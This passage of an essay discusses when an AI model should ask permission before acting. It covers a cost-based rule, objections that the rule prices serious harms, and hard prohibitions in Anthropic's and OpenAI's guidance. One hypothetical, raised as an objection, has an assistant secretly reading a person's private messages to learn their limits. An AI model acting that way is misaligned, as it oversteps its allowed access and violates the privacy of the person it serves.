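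Anthropic relies more openly on the model's judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave, generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures. Anthropic hopes Claude will usually understand a situation well enough to construct any rule the company might have written. This approach avoids procedures like a formula with six inputs. But a developer could still use the formula to check a model's judgment afterwards, by seeing whether the model asks more often when mistakes are harder to undo or when people are less likely to complain.

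### Crossings that are wrong at any price

A common objection to rules like this one is that they put a price on everything. Suppose a crossing that exposes someone's medical history does $10,000 of harm, and a question costs $1. If the chance of a crossing is just under 1 in 10,000, then under the rule the assistant should act without asking. Across a million users, about 100 people would have their medical history exposed to save everyone else a few seconds. The total harm is slightly less than the million dollars the questions would have cost, so by the rule this is the right result. Someone who thinks small conveniences can't add up to justify a serious wrong will reject that result, however carefully the designer chose the numbers.

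The objection is even stronger when the person never finds out. An assistant could learn a lot about someone's limits by secretly reading their private messages. The person would feel no annoyance, so a designer who measured L by annoyance would set L to zero. Counting what the person would mind if they knew fixes that mistake, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh L.

The usual reply is to rule out some actions first and apply the rule only to the rest. OpenAI's guidance has this structure. In the 2025 edition, OpenAI describes its highest-level rules as mostly prohibitions, on matters such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law. Neither users nor developers can override these rules, and when two of them conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 edition puts more emphasis at this level on not exposing private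 personal information.

A developer's list can't include everything a particular person would find unforgivable, so people need a way to add to it, such as the "never" rules in Yan's study.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because a prohibition can only cover kinds of action. We can forbid an assistant to read private messages, but we can't workably forbid everything that might expose a secret. Every email has some chance of reaching the wrong person, so an assistant that refused any risk of serious harm could never send one. The assistant therefore still has to accept small risks of serious harm in permitted work, and someone has to decide how small they must be.

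Asking permission isn't always an adequate safeguard for the prohibited actions either. If a person approves most requests without reading them, a yes to "May I read your private messages?" doesn't show that they would accept the assistant reading their messages. The assistant should wait for the person to bring up actions like this.
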